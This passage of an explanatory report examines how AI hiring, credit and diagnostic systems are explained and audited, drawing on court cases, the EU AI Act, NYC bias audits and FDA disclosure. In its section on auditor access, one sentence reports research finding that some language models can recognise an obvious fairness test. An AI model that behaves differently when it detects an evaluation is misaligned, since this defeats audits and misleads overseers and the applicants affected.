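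Volunteers may differ from their colleagues in other ways. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recruited most of its dermatologists through one mass email and didn't pay them, which probably attracted people with an interest in AI. Wilson and colleagues had people who were not professional recruiters choose between job applicants, and call for studies of professionals. They also had to discard about a third of their data because of failed attention checks and an error in the recommendations.

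Wrong advice was unusually common in several experiments. Half of the predictions in Jabbour's study came from biased models, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. People who see many errors may learn to distrust a system, whereas months of correct advice could make a doctor or recruiter less alert to occasional mistakes. A half-hour task can't show which of these happens at work.

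Few experiments test whether people use the content of an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers falsified explanations of an AI's insulin doses by shuffling the contribution of each property, then showed them to clinicians without warning. If clinicians do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, any benefit must come from merely having an explanation. The test covered only ten cases, but larger experiments could easily include the same control.

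## Observation of deployed systems: audits, lawsuits and disclosure duties

The company that runs a deployed model decides which explanation people see, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide. Rejected applicants often get no explanation at all, but courts and regulators have begun to make some companies reveal more.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information, the agency went to court, arguing that the rest of its method was a trade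 secret.

According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and showed her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal. If so, the explanation was unfaithful, and people noticed only because CK had been refused a €10 contract despite a very good score; she could not have spotted a false explanation that came with a low score.

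The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to what the system did. It must also be concise and easy to understand, and a model's complexity does not excuse a company from giving one. A company therefore does not meet these requirements just by handing over a formula or describing every step in detail. For example, the tiny hiring network in the opening section can be written in three lines, but few applicants could tell from them how a certificate would change their score.

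The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation could help her decide what to challenge. If she learned that she would have got the contract at a different address, for example, she would know that her address was a criterion. The agency would not have to show in the same explanation that an address is a good reason to refuse someone a phone contract. She could raise that question by using her separate right to contest the decision.

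An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and other scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after, so that she could check her own. As a compromise, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can't keep a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice, notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute.

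This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The right may still not apply when an employer's recruiters actually weigh a score against other evidence. However, the experiments with biased recommendations suggest that human reviewers often just follow the score.

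#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision with help from AI. Someone whom the decision seriously affects can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, and it covers hiring much better than diagnosis or machinery:

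| Use | Treatment in the Act | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Listed in Annex III | Yes |
| Reading X-rays | Usually high-risk as a medical device, under separate rules | No |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Listed in Annex III | Yes |
| Safety of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply | Listed in Annex III, but Article 86 makes an exception | No |
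| Monitoring an ordinary factory motor | Usually not listed | No |

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and since the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, applicants probably can't rely on it before then. It is also unclear how much they will learn. An employer might accurately describe the software's role by saying that it ranked an applicant 212th and that the company interviewed the top 20, without explaining what the ranking was based on. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements of the decision" include the model's criteria.

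### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general right to an explanation, so applicants who suspect that a model rejected them usually have to sue for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using Workday's platform and was turned down every time. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the rejections often came within minutes.

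Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three tools now at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider. Workday added the last two after it bought HiredScore in 2024.

The most detailed court document is the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), in which Judge Rita Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. According to the order, Workday's Candidate Skills Match reports its result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as not yet scored. Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, but Judge Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised "job recommendations" and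 that a "low" label could count as denying someone a recommendation.

Mobley alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. The plaintiffs have to show a significant disadvantage, identify the practice or selection criterion responsible, and show that it caused the disadvantage. At this preliminary stage, Judge Lin accepted Workday's whole AI recommendation system as the practice. The plaintiffs could therefore go ahead without knowing which properties of a résumé the software rewards.

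#### The vendor's AI and the employer's settings

Under Judge Lin's reasoning, Workday is not liable when its software only carries out criteria that the employer chose. Similarly, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones. The age claim covers only people whom Workday's own AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the person automatically.

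The distinction is easy to apply to a filter the employer sets, such as a required driving licence. Candidate Skills Match is harder to classify, because the employer writes the job posting but Workday's software identifies the skills in it and checks whether a résumé shows them. If an employer required management experience and the software did not count running a night shift, a rejected applicant would have no way to tell whether the employer's requirement or Workday's rule for meeting it was to blame.

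Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, advises employers to record which AI features they turned on, which criteria they set and why. This is sensible, since an employer without such records would struggle to defend its settings. But the records would explain only the employer's part of the decision.

#### What the plaintiffs could not get

To measure a disadvantage, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how the software scored them and what happened next. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday has no legal right to obtain this data from its customers on demand. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

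Judge Lin then sent back the question of whether Workday already possesses the data, since it is stored on the company's servers. According to Strydom, the answer in July 2026 was that it does not, because the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts stop it from freely opening. The plaintiffs can still ask the employers for the data, but there are hundreds of employers.

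Workday also did not have to reveal its own tests of Candidate Skills Match for bias. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covers the tests. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the magistrate judge disagreed. Under this ruling, a vendor can advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret. Maatman and colleagues report that Workday did have to produce the workforce reports it files with the federal government, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

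#### The latest rulings

In June 2026 Judge Lin let several claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also kept a claim that the software can treat signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. The points table in the opening section openly rewarded a work history without gaps, but the plaintiffs have to argue about whether Workday's tools contain such a criterion.

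On 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. In November, Workday asked her to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

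No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. That may be true of the inputs, but the hospital cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race either. Workday also says that, for most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday further argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

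In another argument, Workday compares 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. Most applications fail with or without the feature, so these accounts are weak evidence about its effect. If employers without it interviewed 6% of older applicants and those with it interviewed 3%, nearly all older applicants in both groups would still report rejection or silence. A proper comparison of how applicants fare with and without the feature could be strong evidence, but the plaintiffs would need the applicant data that Workday did not have to hand over.

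Workday gave the often repeated figure of 1.1 billion as the number of applications that employers rejected using its platform over the period, whether or not any AI had scored them.

### Eightfold and the credit-reporting law

In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold, another company that sells hiring software. They argue that its reports on applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that collect information about people and sell it to lenders or employers. This claim doesn't require them to prove discrimination.

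According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, the complaint accuses Eightfold of secretly scoring applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) adds that the company allegedly gathers data from social media profiles and other online sources, and that its customers include Microsoft and Chevron. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold also allegedly labels people, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert".

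If the plaintiffs win, employers would have to get an applicant's permission for such a report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant could then correct mistakes, which would greatly help anyone Eightfold had confused with a person of the same name. But an applicant with an accurate file and a score of 2 might learn what data Eightfold held, but not how that data led to the score.

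In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the software analyses information people provide themselves. The two sides therefore disagree about both the law and the source of the data.

### State rules

State law matters more now that the federal government opposes disparate-impact claims. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a federal memo from June 2026, according to which enforcing such claims conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

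California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Employers must keep the data from these tools for four years, and courts can consider whether they tested for bias. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will give people a right to information about the logic of a system that replaces or largely replaces human judgment in decisions such as hiring. A bill awaiting the governor's signature in September 2026 would ban employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss or discipline workers, but it does not cover hiring.

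Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have given rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, including how much an AI system had contributed, and a chance to appeal to a person. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law still requires an explanation of the system's role after an unfavourable decision.

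Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The rule doesn't require employers to publish anything, but it gives them a good reason to find out what their software does.

### What a New York City audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools every year. Employers must publish a summary and tell applicants that they use such a tool. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

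impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get through. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.50 |
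| Job B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.63 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 0.92 |

The published impact ratio for women could look fine at 0.92 even though women applying for job B and men applying for job A do badly. The men's impact ratio for job A is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. A long-standing federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Sellers mentions Stanford University research that found a real hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out Black applicants.

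For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss disparities among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even when the ten highest scores all belong to men. An employer that interviews only the top ten would then interview no women.

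None of these calculations uses the model's internal workings, so a tool that rewards experience and one that rewards squash could have the same impact ratios. A low ratio does not prove that a criterion is unjustified, because a smaller share of one group may hold a licence that the job requires. The audit leaves out age and disability, so even a perfect result would not answer Mobley's claims on those grounds.

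Enforcement has been weak. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city's consumer and worker protection department has mostly waited for complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the law's first two years. When the department reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

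The low number of complaints is unsurprising, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that breaks the law by not announcing its tool also hides the evidence. A missing audit does not always prove a violation, because employers can decide for themselves that a tool falls outside the law on the grounds that their recruiters don't rely on it enough.

### What makers of diagnostic software disclose

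The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic AI products before companies can sell them, and publishes a summary for most of the products it clears. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommends that makers tell users a model's inputs and outputs, how they trained and tested it, how well it works for different groups of patients, and where it is known to fail. It suggests putting this information in a model card, a short document with a standard layout. The law does not require makers to follow these recommendations, and even a complete model card would not list the criteria a network had learned.

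The public summaries have often lacked much of this information. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the documents for 692 products. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. Fewer than half gave detailed results on how well the product worked.

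Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, had earlier looked at 130 products and found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them. Testing at several sites matters because a network may have learned to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia networks did.

The FDA also receives confidential material, so a gap in a public summary doesn't prove that the maker skipped a test. The agency may know that a product worked at five hospitals when the summary mentions none. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the summaries and whatever the makers agree to tell it. Its best protection is to test each product on the records of its own past patients, which doesn't require the maker to disclose anything about the network.

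Most factory monitors have no comparable public disclosure, and it is less necessary because the owner of a motor can make access to the model a condition of purchase and can take the bearing apart after an alarm.

### What auditors can learn with different access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They want auditors to see the model's internals as well, along with its training data and documentation. The cases in this section and the earlier ones suggest what each kind of access adds:

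| Access | What an auditor can find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past decisions | Whether groups fare differently, as in a Local Law 144 audit | Which criterion is responsible |
| Running the model on chosen inputs | Whether changing a name, a gap or a watermark changes the score | Criteria that nobody thought to test |
| The model's weights | Whether information about race or gender inside the model affects its decisions | Whether the label was a sensible thing to predict |
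| Training data, labels and documentation | Whether a shortcut or an unsuitable label is likely | Whether the trained model actually uses the shortcut |

An auditor who chooses a model's inputs can learn a lot from the outputs alone. This is how the German journalists showed that a bookshelf changed an applicant's personality score. Running the model is also the most direct way to check a counterfactual explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested. If a credit agency says a different address would have changed its decision, an expert can change the address and run the model again.

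An audit of a decision works only if the auditor tests the same system that made it. An operator could supply a newer version or one with different settings. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that some language models can recognise an obvious fairness test. An auditor with access to the stored weights and the logs can confirm which version scored an applicant and rerun the original case, but outsiders who send made-up résumés to a public website can't.

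Weights alone are not enough for an audit either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital cost model using patients' medical records, and the weights would not have exposed it. An auditor of a hiring model would need evidence of how well people did the job, which employers rarely have for the applicants they rejected.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this material secret, but an auditor's findings can be public even if the model isn't. The procedure in CK's case makes this possible in Europe by having an authority or court examine the protected material. The authority needs someone who can test a model, such as the expert the Vienna court appointed. The New York comptroller's audit suggests that not every authority will have such a person, since the city department missed most of the possible violations even though it only had to check whether companies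 had published their audits and notices.
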